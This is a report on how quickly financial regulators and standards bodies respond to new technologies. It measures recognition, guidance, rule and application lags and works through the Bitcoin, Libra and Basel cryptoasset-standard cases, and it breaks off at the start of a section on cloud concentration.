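# How fast regulators, central banks and standards bodies respond to sudden technology announcements

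## What is being measured, and how

When a company or research team announces a new technical capability, the authorities that oversee banks, markets and computer systems have to work out whether it matters to them and what to tell the people they oversee. How long that takes varies widely. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve gathered the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about it. By contrast, cryptographers announced a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and a plan from NIST (2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets its retirement for 31 December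 2030, at least 25 years later. SHA-1 is a hash function, an algorithm that reduces a message to a short string of characters so that anyone can check whether the message has changed.

The comparison is a little unfair. The meeting placed no duty on anyone, while the 2030 date marks the end of a withdrawal that NIST began in 2006, when it urged users to move to stronger functions. Comparing two delays requires deciding which day each one starts and which kind of response ends it.

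### What the authorities can issue

Regulators can usually issue both binding rules and advice. Australia's regulator for banks, insurers and pension funds, APRA, puts its legal requirements into prudential and reporting standards, and supports them with practice guides, letters and answers to common questions. The practice guides often discuss the law but do not create enforceable requirements.

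Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, which gives them a similar set of tools. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (2021) adopted a rule stating that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that the agencies do not take enforcement action based on it.

Standards bodies mostly depend on others to make their standards binding. At the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), central banks and bank supervisors from many countries agree on common requirements by consensus. Under its *Charter*, these decisions have no legal force, but members commit to writing the standards into their national rules. NIST writes Federal Information Processing Standards for US government computers, and the Secretary of Commerce approves them, but even these are not always mandatory for federal agencies. Statutes, regulations and government policies determine whether agencies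 must follow NIST's other main series of security guidelines or are only encouraged to.

Texts called "standards" differ in how binding they are. An APRA standard is law for an Australian bank, a Basel standard is a commitment between authorities, and a NIST standard is voluntary for private companies. The force of a text matters for measuring delay, whatever its title. The instruments below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

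| Instrument | What it is | What it obliges firms to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A speech, press release or interview in which an official acknowledges the capability | Nothing |
| Alert | A short technical warning, often from a cybersecurity agency, with steps that reduce the danger | Usually nothing |
| Supervisory letter | A message from a supervisor to the firms it oversees, setting out what it expects | Nothing in law, though the sender also inspects the firm |
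| Guidance or standard | A longer text on good practice, or a technical specification | Nothing by itself, unless a law, contract or regulator makes it compulsory |
| Binding rule | A law or regulation that an authority has formally adopted | Compliance, once the rule applies |
| Date of application | The day on which the duty begins | Compliance from that day |

More formal responses tend to take longer because they require more procedure. For example, the Federal Reserve's rule on guidance largely repeats a statement the agency issued in September 2018, but the Board did not adopt the rule until 31 March 2021, about two and a half years later.

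The last row is a moment rather than a document, but it is listed separately because a rule can apply long after it is adopted. APRA's *Standards and practice guides* lists a guide on interest rate risk as final but not in force until 1 January 2027. A single rule can also have several such dates. The European Union's AI Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) notes that the Act's central requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for some products and 2 August 2028 for others.

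### Four lags, in days

Four measures of delay correspond to these instruments. For example, suppose that on 6 March 2023 a university team publishes a method for copying a customer's voice well enough to pass telephone banking identity checks. Every delay starts from that day, the announcement date.

| Event | Date | Days since announcement | Name of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank governor warns about the method in a speech | 16 March 2023 | 10 | Recognition lag |
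| The supervisor publishes a letter telling banks to add a further identity check | 4 July 2023 | 120 | Guidance lag |
| The regulator adopts a rule against relying on voice alone | 14 May 2024 | 435 | Rule lag |
| Banks must comply with the rule | 1 January 2025 | 667 | Application lag |

The recognition lag ends with the first official statement about the capability. The guidance lag ends with the first published guidance or standard that addresses it. Supervisory letters count as guidance. The rule lag ends when an authority adopts a binding rule, and the application lag ends when the duty to comply begins.

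All four lags start on the same day, so they overlap and should not be added together. Subtracting one from another shows the time between steps. Here, the authorities took 315 days to move from the letter to the rule, then gave banks 232 days to prepare. Guidance can also have an application date. If the letter asked banks to add the extra check by 30 September 2023, the application lag was 208 days for the guidance and 667 days for the rule, so anyone who quotes an application lag has to name the instrument.

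Other writers measure to a later point. Liu, who writes about robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body, defines governance lag as the delay and the mismatch in capability between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with its consequences. The response must be substantive, meaning that it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and early consultations do not end the lag, so by that test the governor's speech does not count, and perhaps the letter does not either. This report keeps the four lags separate because a warning sometimes changes what firms do, and a single figure would hide the difference between a quick warning and a slow rule. Liu has a point, since an official can acknowledge a danger within hours and then do nothing for years,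 and a reader who shares that view can ignore the recognition lag.

### Which day starts the clock

The choice of announcement date can change the measured delay more than anything the authorities did. Suppose the university team had told the supervisor about its method on 5 December 2022, under an embargo (an agreed period when only selected parties know of a discovery). The supervisor would then have taken 211 days to write its letter, rather than 120. Suppose also that the published method worked only in a laboratory, and that someone released easy-to-use software on 4 September 2023. If that release counts as the announcement, the letter came 62 days before it.

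Real cases have the same difficulty. Anthropic has said that it discussed Mythos with US officials before the release, so the same-day meeting was not necessarily a same-day reaction. The meeting was also private, and it is debatable whether a closed meeting counts as an official statement. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) reported it on 9 April, two days later, citing unnamed sources.

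Anyone can check the date a capability became public, which makes it a useful starting point for measuring response times. But counting from that date makes institutions look faster if they had private warning, and slower if the first announcement was obscure or purely theoretical. Where an embargo or a later, more practical demonstration makes a large difference, the report should also give the date of the private warning or the demonstration.

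### Cases that have not finished

Sometimes no response has come by the time observation ends. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, meaning that we know only the minimum delay. The same problem arises in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive.

Leaving out countries that have not yet adopted rules makes the average response look faster than it is. For example, five countries face the same technology. Three adopt rules after 200, 300 and 400 days, and the other two have adopted nothing when the count stops at day 1,000. The average over the three finished cases is 300 days. Including the other two at 1,000 days each raises the average to 580, and even that is a minimum, since neither country has adopted rules yet. The median (the middle value when the cases are in order) is more reliable here. It is 400 days, and it will stay at 400 however long the last two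 countries take.

This effect is strongest for recent technologies. By 5 December 2026, authorities had had 242 days to respond to Mythos, so no response recorded by then can have a longer lag. The SHA-1 record spans two decades and can therefore include much slower responses. A table comparing the two will make recent responses look faster than past ones, partly because slow responses to Mythos have not had time to occur.

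Censoring does not account for an authority that has looked at the technology and decided that it needs no new rule. On a chart, this authority looks the same as a slow one, and calling the time elapsed so far a "minimum delay" assumes that a rule is coming.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told ASU News that he and his colleagues use the term "pacing problem" to describe technology moving faster than the institutions that are supposed to govern it (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures in deadlock, agencies stuck in their own procedures and courts moving very slowly. As a result, obsolete rules govern some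 problems and nobody meaningfully oversees others.

Kaal, in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data*, gives some reasons why rules lag behind technology. Agencies must meet heavier legal and evidentiary burdens to make a rule than they once did, and legislators often need a crisis before they act. Products can also change so fast that a rule is out of date before the agency finishes it.

Not everyone accepts the picture of a race. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objected that it treats law and technology as two things, each at a measurable stage of progress, when nobody has explained why that should be so. Many inventions, she pointed out, need no legal response whatever, and her example is the electric can opener. Trouble arises when a technology makes new forms of conduct possible, and then it takes one of four forms:

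- Society may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new conduct.
- Lawyers may be unsure how existing rules apply to it.
- Existing rules may catch conduct that they should leave alone, or miss conduct that they should catch.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

Bennett Moses agrees that the metaphor contains an important insight, but the criticism affects how one should read a lag. If the problem is uncertainty, short guidance may settle it, and the absence of a binding rule ten years later is not a failure. If the problem is that no law restrains a dangerous new activity, prompt guidance may achieve little, and the rule lag is the more important measure. One cannot tell from the number of days which problem an authority faced.

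### Acting early and acting late

Even an authority that could act instantly would face a second difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, intervention is possible early in a technology's life but its effects are uncertain, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and costly to change.

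Faster institutions would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because a regulator who acts on the first day has very little information. The best lag is therefore longer than zero, at least for some instruments.

Some delay is deliberate, meant to give people who know the subject time to point out mistakes. The Basel Committee generally meets three times a year and must hold a public consultation on every proposed standard, normally for 90 days. The chair can call extra meetings, and the committee can shorten a consultation in exceptional circumstances. On the ordinary timetable, though, a new standard takes at least months, and national authorities still have to write it into their own rules.

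Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes much further and defends doing less. He sees the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, and he thinks the legislation usually does harm. Regulators have to guess where a technology is going. Large firms have the most to gain from shaping the rules, so the rules tend to protect them from smaller rivals. Rules are laborious to revise, so an early mistake can last for years after everyone has recognised it, locking in designs that engineers would otherwise have abandoned. Carvão and colleagues also worry that prescriptive rules may freeze early assumptions into law. Instead of new rules, Dickinson would rely on existing general law on fraud, injury and contract, which judges can extend case by case.

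This is a good argument for a long rule lag where the harm is slow and courts can repair it. It is much weaker as an argument for delaying a public statement or an alert, since an agency can correct a mistaken warning the next morning. It also has little force where attackers whom nobody can identify cause harm within days, because a judge can rule only on a case that someone is able to bring. Dickinson, however, complains that agencies already use guidance and other informal documents to escape the burden of proper rulemaking, which reduces transparency and democratic accountability. Liu, by contrast, argues against delay because the lag precedes the other harms and determines whether officials can detect and reduce them before they become entrenched.

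A long lag may reflect neglect, procedure, or a decision to wait. Telling these apart takes evidence beyond the number of days, such as a consultation paper, a published reason for waiting, or the absence of any public statement.

### Why these six cases

The cases are cryptocurrency, banks' dependence on a few cloud computing providers, the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, cryptographic standards, ChatGPT and Claude Mythos Preview. They are useful to compare because officials left dated public documents on each, and because the authorities involved range from bank supervisors to the engineers who write encryption standards. The delays run from days to decades. The cases also test the method in different ways. Researchers kept Spectre and Meltdown under embargo before the public heard of them, while banks moved to the cloud gradually, so any announcement date for that move is partly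 arbitrary.

The six cases are illustrations, not a random sample. All six became famous, and fame is a likely reason for officials to respond. Capabilities that caused a brief stir and then faded, or that no authority ever noticed, leave few documents, and nobody can say how many there were. An average over the six would therefore describe only those six. Liu likewise calls the historical examples in his argument, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, illustrative and not predictive. Comparing the cases can suggest why one authority moved sooner than another, but it cannot prove why, because the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. For example, Mythos had the US Treasury's attention on its first day, whereas Bitcoin began with a paper that hardly any officials read.

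## Cryptocurrency: Bitcoin and Facebook's Libra

A cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries in a shared database called a blockchain. Many computers each keep a copy, and cryptography stops people from spending the same money twice, which is normally a bank's job. Bitcoin was the first cryptocurrency to spread widely. On 31 October 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in a short paper posted to a mailing list for cryptographers, then released the software in January 2009.

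On 18 June 2019 Facebook announced its own digital currency, Libra. Like Bitcoin, it would use a blockchain, but a Geneva-based association of companies was to run it. Libra was to be a stablecoin, a coin designed to keep a steady value, backed by a reserve of bank deposits and short-term government debt. Ministers and legislators criticised Libra the same day, whereas Bitcoin drew no comparable reaction for more than two years.

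### The first official texts on Bitcoin

Regulators had very little to react to at first. When Nakamoto's paper appeared in 2008, Bitcoin had no market price, and supervisors had no firm to inspect or customers to protect. Even in May 2010, bitcoins were worth so little that a programmer in Florida spent 10,000 of them on two pizzas.

On 1 June 2011, the website Gawker described Silk Road, an online market where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoin. Within a week, two US senators, Charles Schumer and Joe Manchin, asked the Attorney General and the Drug Enforcement Administration to shut the market down, and Schumer described bitcoin as a form of money laundering. If that counts as the first official statement, the recognition lag is about 950 days. But senators do not supervise financial firms, and their complaint was mainly about drugs.

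The European Central Bank (ECB) published its report *Virtual Currency Schemes* in October 2012, four years after the Bitcoin paper. It covered Bitcoin alongside the Linden Dollar, the currency of the online world Second Life. The ECB concluded that such schemes were too small, and too loosely connected to the ordinary economy, to threaten price or financial stability. It added that this could change if they grew, and that the public might blame central banks if a scheme failed. Six months earlier, the FBI had prepared an internal assessment of Bitcoin's appeal to criminals, which later leaked. Public statements alone therefore make the authorities look somewhat less alert than they were.

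The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces rules against money laundering, gave firms guidance they could act on. On 18 March 2013, 1,599 days after Nakamoto's paper, it explained how its existing regulations applied to virtual currencies. People who only used bitcoin to buy things had no new duties, but businesses that exchanged it for other people were money transmitters and had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

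Bennett Moses described this kind of problem as uncertainty about how existing rules apply, and guidance was a reasonable response that required no new law. But FinCEN's guidance left a new uncertainty. "Miners", who earn new bitcoins by running the computers that maintain the blockchain, could not tell whether selling those coins made them money transmitters. In January 2014, FinCEN told them that miners acting for themselves were users, not money transmitters.

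FinCEN took 656 days to respond counting from the Gawker article, and 1,599 counting from the Bitcoin paper. The shorter figure better measures how quickly FinCEN moved once there was a practical problem. The longer one shows how much time an authority would have had if it had understood the paper when it appeared, which is more useful for planning ahead.

Other authorities followed over the next few years:

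- On 5 December 2013 the People's Bank of China and other Chinese agencies barred banks and payment companies from dealing in bitcoin. This was among the first binding rules anywhere, 1,861 days after the paper.
- On 4 July 2014 the European Banking Authority (EBA) listed more than 70 risks of virtual currencies and advised national supervisors to discourage banks from buying, holding or selling them.
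- In June 2015 New York State adopted a licence for virtual currency businesses.
- In the same month the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, published guidance that told countries to concentrate on exchanges, the places where virtual currency meets ordinary money.

The FATF's guidance interpreted standards it had written before virtual currencies mattered. The FATF changed the standards in October 2018 and settled the details on 21 June 2019, more than ten years after the Bitcoin paper and, by coincidence, three days after the Libra announcement.

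Most of these texts concern crime. Officials already had well-established law on money laundering, and Bitcoin raised a new form of the same problem. They took much longer to decide how to treat banks that wanted to own bitcoin.

### The Basel Committee, step by step

Bank supervisors had a reason to wait, because banks owned almost no cryptocurrency. The Basel Committee's *Statement on crypto-assets*, published on 13 March 2019, still described banks' direct holdings as very limited, but the committee worried about what might happen as trading platforms grew and firms began to sell new financial products linked to crypto.

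The statement, a short newsletter, set out four minimum expectations for banks in countries that allowed them to deal in crypto. Before buying anything, a bank should analyse the risks and have the expertise to do so. It should include crypto in its ordinary risk management and keep its board informed. It should disclose significant holdings in its accounts, and tell its supervisor about actual and planned activity. The committee also promised to explain "in due course" how much capital banks would need against crypto.

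The Basel Committee took another 1,374 days to finish its standard. In December 2019 it published a discussion paper asking how a prudential requirement for banks' cryptoasset holdings should work. According to Mondaq's *BCBS standard on prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures*, a legal commentary, formal consultations followed in June 2021 and June 2022. The first proposed separating safer cryptoassets from riskier ones, and the second added a limit on how much of the riskier kind a bank could hold. The finished standard, *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (2022), came out on 16 December 2022, five weeks after the exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Members agreed to apply it by 1 January 2025.

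| Step | Date | Days since the Bitcoin paper |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on crypto-assets | 13 March 2019 | 3,785 |
| Discussion paper | 12 December 2019 | 4,059 |
| First consultation | 10 June 2021 | 4,605 |
| Second consultation | 30 June 2022 | 4,990 |
| Standard published | 16 December 2022 | 5,159 |
| Committee announces a later application date | 13 May 2024 | 5,673 |
| Amendments published | 17 July 2024 | 5,738 |
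| Original application date | 1 January 2025 | 5,906 |
| Committee agrees to expedite a review | 19 November 2025 | 6,228 |
| Revised application date | 1 January 2026 | 6,271 |

Public comment took up roughly a fifth of the time between the statement and the standard, in three periods of about 92 days each. The committee spent the rest on analysis, drafting and reaching agreement among its members, during a pandemic and two sharp falls in the crypto market.

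Erik Thedéen, the governor of Sweden's central bank and chair of the Basel Committee, called the committee "one of the first global standard-setting bodies to work on cryptoassets" in *Implementation, innovation and interconnections* (Thedéen, 2025). That is fair if the comparison is with other bodies concerned with the safety of banks. But the FATF, also a global standard-setter, had published its guidance almost four years before the Basel statement, and in 2014 the EBA had advised supervisors to keep European banks away from virtual currencies.

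Measuring the committee's response from 2008 is harsh. December 2017 is a defensible starting point, because that month two Chicago exchanges launched bitcoin futures (contracts that let investors bet on the price without holding the currency), which gave banks a familiar way into the market. Counting from then, the statement took 15 months, but the standard was still slow at five years.

### What the standard requires of a bank

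Banks fund their assets partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Under the Basel rules, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, adds up the results and holds capital of at least 8% of the total. A €100 loan to an ordinary company usually has a risk weight of 100%, so the bank needs at least €8 of capital.

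The highest risk weight in the crypto standard is 1,250%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank that buys €100 of the riskiest cryptoassets must hold €100 of capital against them. It can lose the full €100 without losing depositors' money, but it earns far less on its capital than it would by lending.

The Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset exposures* (2026), the rulebook chapter that has applied since 1 January 2026, divides cryptoassets into four classes and does not assign that weight to every cryptoasset.

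| Class | What belongs in it | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1a | Traditional assets, such as bonds, that owners hold through a blockchain with the same legal rights | Generally the same as for the traditional version |
| Group 1b | Stablecoins that meet strict conditions | Depends on the assets that the coin tracks and on the firm that redeems it |
| Group 2a | Other cryptoassets that meet tests allowing banks to count hedges | The full value of the net position, after allowing for some hedges |
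| Group 2b | Everything else | At least the full value, with no allowance for hedges |

A hedge is a second position that gains when the first one loses. Suppose a bank owns €10 million of a cryptoasset and has also agreed to sell €10 million of it at a fixed price. If the asset is in Group 2a, the bank may partly offset one position against the other. If it is in Group 2b, the bank must hold capital for the larger of the two, here €10 million, as if there were no hedge.

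To qualify for Group 1b, a stablecoin must have reserves that are always worth at least as much as the coins in circulation, even in a severe crisis. Holders must be able to redeem their coins within five calendar days. A supervisor that sets capital and liquidity requirements must oversee the issuer, and the issuer must disclose the value of its reserves every trading day and their composition every week. The committee excluded "algorithmic" stablecoins, which try to hold their price by automatically adjusting the supply of coins. One of these, TerraUSD, had collapsed in May 2022.

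All transactions and participants on the network must also be traceable. This is difficult on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, where anyone can take part under a pseudonym. Most large stablecoins circulate on public blockchains, so even a coin with excellent reserves can fall into Group 2 because of its network.

Banks' total Group 2 holdings should also generally stay below 1% of Tier 1 capital, the part of capital that absorbs losses most reliably, and must not exceed 2%. In the committee's example, a bank has $8,500 of Tier 1 capital, which puts the 1% threshold at $85, and it holds $100 of Group 2 assets. Of these, $20 are in Group 2a, with a weighted value of $200 because of hedging, and $80 are in Group 2b, with a weighted value of $1,000. Without the limits, the total weighted value would be $1,200. If all $100 were in Group 2b, it would be $1,250.

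The bank has gone $15 over, out of the $85 between the 1% and 2% thresholds, so it adds that fraction of the $50 difference:

1,200 + (1,250 − 1,200) × (100 − 85) / (170 − 85) ≈ 1,209

The penalty for a small breach is mild, but the bank must report it at once and correct it quickly. Above 2%, all the bank's Group 2 assets receive the Group 2b treatment.

A bank must also decide which class a cryptoasset belongs to and tell its supervisor before buying it. The supervisor can overrule the classification at any time.

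*Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (2023), a short summary by the Financial Stability Institute, the training arm of the Bank for International Settlements, noted that banks' crypto holdings were still limited. The standard was therefore a precaution, and it seems to have had its main effect early. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Surge Prompts Review of New Global Bank Crypto Rules* (2025) cites senior finance executives who said that banks had largely read the standard as a signal to stay out of crypto. The lag before the standard applied does not capture this effect, because banks were already keeping away years before the application date.

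The standard would have done little about the trouble that reached banks in those years. In March 2023 Silvergate, a Californian bank that took deposits from crypto firms, announced that it would close after those firms had withdrawn much of their money. A capital charge on a bank's own bitcoin does not address the risk of relying on such depositors.

### A review before the standard applied

The committee postponed the standard once, by a year, and revised it in the meantime. The Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024) mainly clarified which stablecoins could qualify for Group 1b. US regulators had warned banks about crypto for years, but in 2025 the White House embraced the industry.

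*Rethink crypto rules, global trade groups urge Basel Committee* (MLex, 2025) reports that on 19 August 2025 the Global Financial Markets Association and seven other industry groups asked the committee to pause its crypto standard, arguing that it misjudged the risks and would hold back innovation. According to PYMNTS's *Basel Chair Calls for New Crypto Rules for Banks*, they also complained that the capital charges were punitive and out of step with modern risk management. These groups represent firms that would profit from looser rules, so their view of the risk should not be taken on trust. They had a case on stablecoins, though, because the standard could put a coin backed by safe government debt in the same class as a speculative token.

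Thedéen partly agreed. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Boom Might Spur Review of Rules, Basel Chair Says* (2025) quotes him on 15 October saying that stablecoins were "not the focal point" when the committee wrote the rules in 2022, and that this was one reason to review the rules. The admission is odd because Libra had put stablecoins at the top of the international agenda three years before the committee finished the standard.

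The larger difficulty was that important members would not apply the standard. According to PYMNTS, the United States and Britain had refused to enact the rules, and Thedéen told the *Financial Times* on 19 November that the rules needed a different approach. He expected agreement to be hard because regulators held different views. The European Union had applied the rules only in part, leaving out provisions on blockchains open to anyone, according to PostTrade 360's *Global bank regulators to rethink crypto capital rules*.

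On the same day, 43 days before the standard was due to apply, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to expedite a review of selected parts of it. The committee kept the date, so the standard took effect on 1 January 2026 while those parts were under review.

Progress since then has been slow for an expedited review. In February the Basel Committee (2026) took note of the work and promised an update later in the year, and in May the Basel Committee (2026) repeated the promise in almost the same words. The latest news, from 3 December 2026, is that the committee announced it was continuing the review and would give an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Japanese financial news site FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026). The committee did not disclose which parts it was reviewing and has not decided to change anything.

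The bank supervisors' committee published a standard after 5,159 days. The standard was not yet a binding rule, and each country takes its own time to make it one. A country that has declined to adopt the standard is a right-censored case, meaning that its wait has not ended and may never end. The United States and Britain have reviewed the standard and decided against it in its present form.

### Libra

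Facebook had more than two billion users in June 2019 and planned to put Libra into Messenger and WhatsApp in the first half of 2020. Libra's 28 founding members included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber. Officials could expect Libra to find users because people already had Facebook's apps on their phones.

Politicians responded to Libra on the day Facebook announced it, a recognition lag of zero days. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that Libra must not become a sovereign currency and asked the central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, for a report. In Washington, Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called on Facebook to halt development.

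On 21 June, three days later, the governor of the Banque de France announced a G7 working group led by Benoît Cœuré of the ECB. On 10 July the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, told Congress that Libra raised serious concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability, and that the project should not go ahead until Facebook had dealt with them. Both houses of Congress held hearings the following week.

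The working group reported on 18 October 2019, 122 days after Libra was announced. It separated risks that any stablecoin presents, such as unclear legal rights for holders, from those that appear only at global scale. If hundreds of millions of people held their savings in Libra, a central bank's interest rates might have less effect, and a rush to redeem coins could force the sale of a very large reserve in a few days. The group's central recommendation was that no global stablecoin should start operating until its sponsors had dealt with the legal and regulatory risks. The text counts as guidance because it set out what governments expected of the sponsors.

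The response was also effective, partly because of who the sponsors were. On 8 October two US senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that joining Libra could bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. PayPal had already left the project, and the three companies withdrew on 11 October, before the association had held its first formal meeting. In December the EU's governments and the European Commission declared that no such arrangement should begin in the Union until the risks had been addressed.

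The association then tried to satisfy regulators by changing the design. In April 2020 it dropped the single worldwide coin as its main product in favour of coins that each tracked one national currency, and gave up its plan to open the network to anyone. In December 2020 it renamed the project Diem. It withdrew its application for a Swiss licence in May 2021 and moved to the United States, where it planned to issue a dollar coin through Silvergate Bank. On 31 January 2022 the association sold its assets to Silvergate for about $182 million. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead.

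Libra never launched, although no regulator formally refused it permission. Over 958 days, officials stopped it with speeches, letters, a report and private conversations. This approach was fast, but it is less satisfactory as a way of governing because the sponsors never received a reasoned decision that they could challenge in court. Dickinson's complaint that agencies use informal texts to escape the burden of proper rulemaking fits this case well.

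The same methods could not have worked on Bitcoin, which had no chief executive to summon to a hearing and no partner companies whose other business depended on the goodwill of regulators. Officials spoke to banks and exchanges, but the Bitcoin network kept running.

### The rules that followed

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of the G20 countries, published ten recommendations on global stablecoins on 13 October 2020, 483 days after the Libra announcement. It recommended to governments that authorities have the legal powers to regulate such a coin, that they cooperate across borders, and that a coin meet all the relevant requirements before it starts operating. The FSB revised these recommendations in July 2023 and added a second set covering other crypto activities.

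The European Union wrote the most complete law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA). The Commission proposed it on 24 September 2020, and the Union adopted it on 31 May 2023. Its stablecoin provisions applied from 30 June 2024 and the rest from 30 December 2024.

Under MiCA, an issuer needs authorisation and must let holders redeem their coins. Issuers may not pay interest, because that would encourage people to treat a stablecoin as a savings account. Some provisions look as if they were written with Facebook in mind. An issuer of a coin that tracks a basket of currencies must stop issuing more of it if its use for everyday payments exceeds one million transactions and €200 million a day within a single currency area. One criterion for stricter supervision is whether the issuer is an online platform that the EU has designated as a "gatekeeper".

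These provisions began to apply more than two years after Libra had ended, so regulators could not have relied on MiCA alone to deal with it. The provisions were still useful because other companies had issued stablecoins in the meantime.

The United States was one of the first countries to object to Libra but one of the last large economies to legislate. In July 2019 House Democrats circulated a draft bill to keep large technology platforms out of finance, but it did not become law. The president signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025, 2,222 days after the Libra announcement.

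The Act limits who may issue a stablecoin for payments, and it requires reserves such as cash and short-term Treasury debt worth at least as much as the coins. Issuers must publish the composition of their reserves every month, and they may not pay interest. The Act also restricts plans like Facebook's, since a public company whose main business is not finance may issue a coin only if a committee of senior financial officials agrees unanimously. The Act takes effect 18 months after signature, or 120 days after regulators complete their rules if that comes sooner. The latest possible date is 18 January 2027, so the application lag is at most 2,771 days.

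Libra may have started this debate, but Congress acted in 2025 because the stablecoin industry had become large and wanted a legal footing, and because a friendly administration supported the bill. A law can both restrain and promote an industry, and the rule lag does not show which purpose led Congress to pass it.

On 16 October 2025 the FSB published a review of how far countries had carried out its recommendations. It found progress on regulating crypto activities but less on stablecoins, and significant gaps and inconsistencies between countries. Cross-border cooperation was also patchy, which matters because crypto companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Six years after the G7 reacted to Libra within days, many governments still had no finished framework for stablecoins.

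The reviewers compared national rules with the FSB's recommendations, so a country can score well even if its authorities rarely enforce its rules. Unlike the individual success stories, however, the review includes countries that have not acted.

### Comparing the delays

The two cases are furthest apart at the beginning.

| Measure | Bitcoin | Libra |
|---|---|---|
| First official reaction | About 950 days (US senators) or 1,460 days (ECB) | Same day |
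| First guidance | 1,599 days (FinCEN) | 122 days (G7 report) |
| First binding rule, in any of the countries discussed here | 1,861 days (China) | 1,443 days (MiCA) |
| Basel standard for banks | 5,159 days | 1,277 days |
| MiCA adopted | 5,325 days | 1,443 days |
| First MiCA provisions that cover it | 5,904 days | 1,839 days |

Guidance on Libra came about 13 times as fast as guidance on Bitcoin, but the first binding rule came only about a fifth sooner. The choice of countries explains some of this. China's agencies could bind banks by issuing a notice, whereas MiCA had to pass through the European Parliament and the governments of 27 countries. Still, the pattern is plausible, because public alarm can get a minister to speak or a working group to meet almost at once, while a legislature still has to negotiate a text.

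The last three rows measure the same documents from two different starting points. The Basel Committee published one standard covering both Bitcoin and Libra, and its response to Libra looks four times as fast because Bitcoin came more than ten years earlier. The comparison of speed should therefore rest mainly on the first two rows.

### Were regulators simply better prepared?

Libra, unlike Bitcoin, had a famous sponsor and an existing base of potential users, which may partly explain why officials responded to it faster. Libra also came ten years later, when officials understood blockchains and had already written about them. Perhaps any new cryptocurrency in 2019 would have met a quick response.

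There is good evidence that officials had prepared. The Basel Committee had issued its statement 97 days before the Libra announcement. In January 2019 the EBA and another European authority had advised the Commission on how EU law applied to cryptoassets and where it fell short, so work towards something like MiCA was already under way. Cœuré chaired an international committee on payment systems that had reported on digital currencies in 2018. The FATF had already brought virtual assets into its standards, and in 2020 it told the G20 that those standards covered stablecoins too. The decade of work on Bitcoin plainly saved time in dealing with money laundering.

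Earlier work on Bitcoin helped less with the issues that alarmed the G7 most about Libra, which were runs on its reserve, competition with national currencies and the power of a large technology company. Most of the early texts on Bitcoin dealt with crime and consumer losses, and the ECB had judged in 2012 that virtual currencies were too small to affect monetary policy. The G7 group could instead draw on older thinking about payment systems and investment funds, which would have been available without Bitcoin.

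Preparation made a quick response possible but did not prompt one, and Tether, a stablecoin that tracks the dollar, is a more telling comparison. It had been on the market since 2014, and by June 2019 people held roughly $3.5 billion of it. The technology was similar, and the same officials had the same body of work to draw on. They also had good reason for concern, since critics had long doubted whether Tether's reserves were complete. Yet the G7 formed no working group on Tether in nearly five years.

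Like Libra, Tether had a named company behind it, so having someone to hold accountable is not enough to attract finance ministers' attention. The messaging service Telegram is a partial second test of this. In 2018 it raised $1.7 billion for a cryptocurrency aimed at its own users, then about 200 million people. The US securities regulator sued in October 2019 to stop the launch and won an injunction under existing securities law. The G7 did not set up a group for Telegram either.

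Scale seems to best explain the speed of the first reaction, while the named sponsor seems to better explain why the reaction worked. Four cases are too few to prove this. Facebook had been in trouble over privacy since the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, and many politicians already distrusted it, so a less controversial company with as many users might have had a gentler reception.

Officials' attention to Libra faded before they had fixed the regulatory gap it exposed. They had stopped one company's stablecoin, but the stablecoins already on the market kept growing. By the autumn of 2025 these were worth about $300 billion in total, with Tether the largest, and their growth led the Basel Committee to reopen its standard.

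## Cloud concentration in banking

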